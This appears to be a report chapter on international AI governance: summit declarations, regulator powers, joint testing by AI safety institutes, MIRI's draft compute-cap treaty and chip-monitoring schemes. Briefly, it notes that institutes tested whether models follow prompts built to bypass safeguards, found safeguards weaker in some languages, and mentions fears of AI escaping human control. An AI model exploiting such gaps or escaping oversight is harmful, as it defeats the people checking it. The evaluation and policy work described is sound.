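Wider coalitions have been easy to form when members had to commit to little. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, ministers signed a statement that went slightly further, promising to work on identifying the level at which a model's risks would become severe. China attended but did not sign it.

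In Paris in February 2025, about 60 parties, including China, India and the European Union, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little about national security. By 2026 Britain was asking for international standards that the American government did not want. Both countries, along with China, endorsed the declaration of a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but it contained no specific commitments.

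The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. For private companies, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". This flexibility, which is in line with Gilligan's argument, let the United States sign without promising European-style rules for its companies. Because the treaty also leaves out national defence, exempts national security activities and largely exempts research, it requires almost nothing of a developer training a frontier model.

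In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China presented it as a way to share AI's benefits, especially with developing countries, and to coordinate rules. Help with technology gives poorer countries a reason to join, as the fund under the Montreal Protocol did. But they would join to gain access to AI, not to limit it, and few of them could build a frontier model anyway.

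In September 2026 all members of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, endorsed the Carolina Principles, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles are a non-binding call for restraint by regulators rather than developers. Under them, governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid new regulatory bodies and consider the cost of delaying useful products. China and Russia both agreed. Neither China nor the European Union had to give up a regulator, because China already regulates AI through existing agencies and the EU had set up its AI Office two years earlier.

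Britain now wants the same group to adopt something more demanding. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
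- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

| Agreement or proposal | Members | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To recognise the danger and cooperate |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | The US, Britain, the EU and others, but not China | To protect rights, with defence and most research left out |
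| Paris, 2025 | About 60, including China but not the US or Britain | To support broad principles |
| China's organisation, proposed 2025 | Open to all countries | To share technology and coordinate rules |
| Carolina Principles, 2026 | The whole G20 | To avoid new regulators |
| Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 | The whole G20, if it agrees | To keep control of AI and allow independent checks |

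Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to draft principles that each country then applied itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Banks were already failing in 2008, so governments hardly had to argue about whether the danger was real, whereas they still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Britain would also be asking others for independent checks that British law doesn't yet require of developers.

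The G20 works by consensus, so the American government could block an AI compact or insist that existing bodies carry it out. Other members could go ahead without the United States. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* describes how most of them adopted a declaration that covered AI at the 2025 Johannesburg summit, which the United States did not attend. A compact without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to restrain, though the remaining members could still set conditions for selling models in their markets.

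Britain has until the summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 to persuade the doubters. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

### What a regulator can demand

Even governments that agree on a standard may be unable to apply it in the same way, because their regulators have very different powers.

| Regulator | Power over a frontier developer | Main gap |
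|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and impose fines | Depends mainly on the developer offering models in Europe |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | A developer can refuse |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models by agreement | A developer can refuse |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can keep a public service from launching until it has passed an assessment and registered | Does not cover models that a company uses only internally |

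The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer can avoid much of this risk by delaying a model's release in Europe or not releasing it there, which would not slow its training anywhere else.

The British and American institutes have less power, but some developers let them test models before release. A company can give a voluntary tester early access without worrying that the results will lead directly to a fine, but it can also stop giving access. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute in 2026 (The Business Times, *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*).

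In China, companies that offer generative AI to the public must assess its security and register it. This process works much like licensing, but it was designed mainly to control the content that models produce. Under a national standard, companies are to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that their model refuses at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse. Political content is prominent among these. So a Chinese regulator and a European one could both require "safety testing" and mean largely different tests.

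None of the four systems reliably covers a model that its developer uses only to build its next model, which is the use that most worries Amodei and Burnham. A coalition of these regulators would therefore need new powers in almost every member country, as well as a common standard.

### Testing the same model in several countries

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has tried to work across these differences since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its first joint test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In a second, led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. They checked whether the models would leak private information, help with crimes or follow prompts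 designed to get around their safeguards. A third exercise tested AI agents for leaks, fraud and cyberattacks.

The members' differences helped in the second test, because the institutes needed native speakers to judge the answers and no single member had them for all ten languages. The testers found that a model's safeguards could be weaker in some languages than in English and that AI systems used as judges were not always reliable, problems that a group of English-speaking institutes might have missed.

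The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, probably partly because of secrecy. An institute that tests a closed model by agreement can share only what the company allows, and European officials who obtain documents under the AI Act must by law keep them confidential. If a company decided separately about each institute, with a 90 percent chance of letting each one take part in a test, the chance that two institutes could both take part would be 81 percent, but the chance for all ten would be about 35 percent.

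In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both closed models, before their release. The institutes had similar powers, and their governments were used to sharing secrets with each other. Similarity helped in this case, though the countries' long alliance may have mattered more than their similar institutions.

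Governments can also restrict access to AI models. Business Standard reports that the United States briefly used export controls to block foreign access to some of Anthropic's technology. Similar controls could prevent an allied country's institute from testing a company's models, even if the company wanted them tested.

In 2025 the American and British institutes both dropped "safety" from their names, and in December their network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members can still agree on how to measure a model, but they agree less clearly than before on what the measurements are for. A shared method has some value, because two governments that disagree about a limit can still agree on whether a model has reached it. China set up its own AI safety association in 2025 but is not a member, so the network cannot provide a shared method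 between China and its members, where one is most needed.

### A treaty that caps training

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement that would stop the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would verify compliance independently because neither would trust the other's word.

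The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate GPT-4 needed in 2022. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them worked at 40 percent of that speed, they would take about five years to reach the training limit, so a few hidden chips would do little harm.

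The same cap on AI would apply to the United States and China despite their very different values, and neither government would have to explain its reasons for accepting it. An American official might fear a machine that escapes human control, while a Chinese official might fear that the United States will develop advanced AI first. But the two countries' sacrifices would be unequal, because the United States would give up a lead that its officials say decides everything, while China would give up the chance to catch up.

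A fixed cap also becomes looser as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of ability had halved about every eight months. At that rate it would halve six times in four years, so 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what takes 64 times as many today, which is more than GPT-4 needed. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it repeatedly or stop the research that makes training more efficient.

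The ban on such research is probably the weakest point of the MIRI draft. A new idea may need only a few people and a small computer, whereas a training run needs chips and electricity. The ban would also work differently in the United States and China. American researchers could challenge it in court as a limit on free speech, and journalists could expose a secret government programme. A Chinese programme would be easier to hide, as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat was. MIRI's researchers reply that the few people who work on dangerous methods are well known, so intelligence services and whistleblowers could watch them. They add that ideas need testing on large models before anyone can trust them, which the cap would prevent. These measures would make cheating harder, but it would still be easier to hide in a closed state than in an open one.

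Neither government is close to accepting such a treaty, and the draft acknowledges that the political will does not exist. Its strongest counterargument is that political will can change quickly. The American government had shown little interest in talks with China, but it sought them within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. Still, agreeing to a channel for incidents is a much smaller step than giving up the race.

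### Checking the chips

Any cap on training needs a way to check how countries use their chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method with four steps:

- Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
- The developer gives inspectors a record of its training runs.
- Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check that every fingerprint matches a declared run.
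- Governments track chips from the factory, so that none goes missing.

Sampling makes inspection practical. If a secret training run uses a share *f* of a country's chips and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one involved in the run is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the run used 10,000 of a million chips (1 percent), checking 300 would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of detecting it. But inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so they would miss the run if those 10,000 chips were not on the register.

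Checks on chips could ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms inspections, where inspectors learn how to defeat the side they are checking. In principle, a fingerprint can confirm that a training run stayed within the limit without revealing the model or its purpose, so each side would learn less about the other's secrets than it would by sending engineers to inspect.

One objection to using chips that report their own activity is that China would have to trust hardware designed in the United States. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied building any. American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese chip that reported its own activity.

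One reply is to keep the monitoring equipment separate from the chips. Each country could attach devices to the other's data centres to measure power use or the traffic between chips, after both had inspected the design. Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 that governments combine several such methods with interviews and protection for whistleblowers, so that the system would still work if one method failed. Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Whistleblowers are also safer in some countries than in others, so the combined methods would not protect both sides equally.

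China wants advanced chips and the United States wants to know what China does with them, so Washington could sell more chips to data centres that accept monitoring. Selling them in small batches, each after a period of compliance, would be safer because the United States cannot take back chips it has delivered. American officials have shown no sign of wanting such a deal. Its value may also be falling, because Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while they build their own, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

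### Deciding when an agreement ends

Governments that agree to limit AI may do so for different reasons. One may want a pause until researchers know how to control superintelligence. Another may want time to catch up, and a third may want to prepare its workers and its laws. They could all accept the same limit for a few years, but they would want it to end at different times.

The exit rule then determines how long the agreement lasts. Suppose that in any given year one government has a 30 percent chance of concluding that the cap is no longer needed, the other has a 10 percent chance, and neither changes its mind afterwards. If either can end the agreement alone, it will last 2.7 years on average. If both must consent, the same two governments will stay bound by it for more than ten years on average.

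A sovereign state can leave an agreement even if a rule requires both parties to consent, so such a rule is less safe than it seems. The agreement may also have helped the state prepare. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows withdrawal with three months' notice. It gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

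To deter countries from leaving in order to build forbidden systems, the MIRI draft would require a departing country to give twelve months' notice and help inspectors confirm that it could not build such systems afterwards. This would protect the remaining members, but it may deter more countries from joining than from leaving, because governments may refuse to sign a treaty that they could leave only by giving up the ability to build those systems.

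A longer notice period doesn't help much when the parties are unequal. Suppose that without the cap the United States would need 6 months to build a forbidden system and China would need 18. If both stayed bound until the notice ran out, the United States would finish a year before China, whether the notice was one month or two years. China would therefore have more to fear from an American exit than the United States would from a Chinese one.

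The parties could instead raise the cap in small steps. Both would train up to the new limit, check each other's compliance and wait until both were ready before going further. The leader could then never be more than one step ahead, and they would not have to decide in advance when the agreement should end. Each step would also give them new evidence about the danger, which might bring their beliefs closer together.

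The leader would object to waiting for a rival that might delay on purpose. A deadline for each step would limit the delay, since the leader could continue if the follower was not ready within, say, six months. The United States would still lose part of its lead, so it would accept only if it feared an unsafe race more than it valued being first. Bessent's remarks suggest that this was not the case in November 2026.
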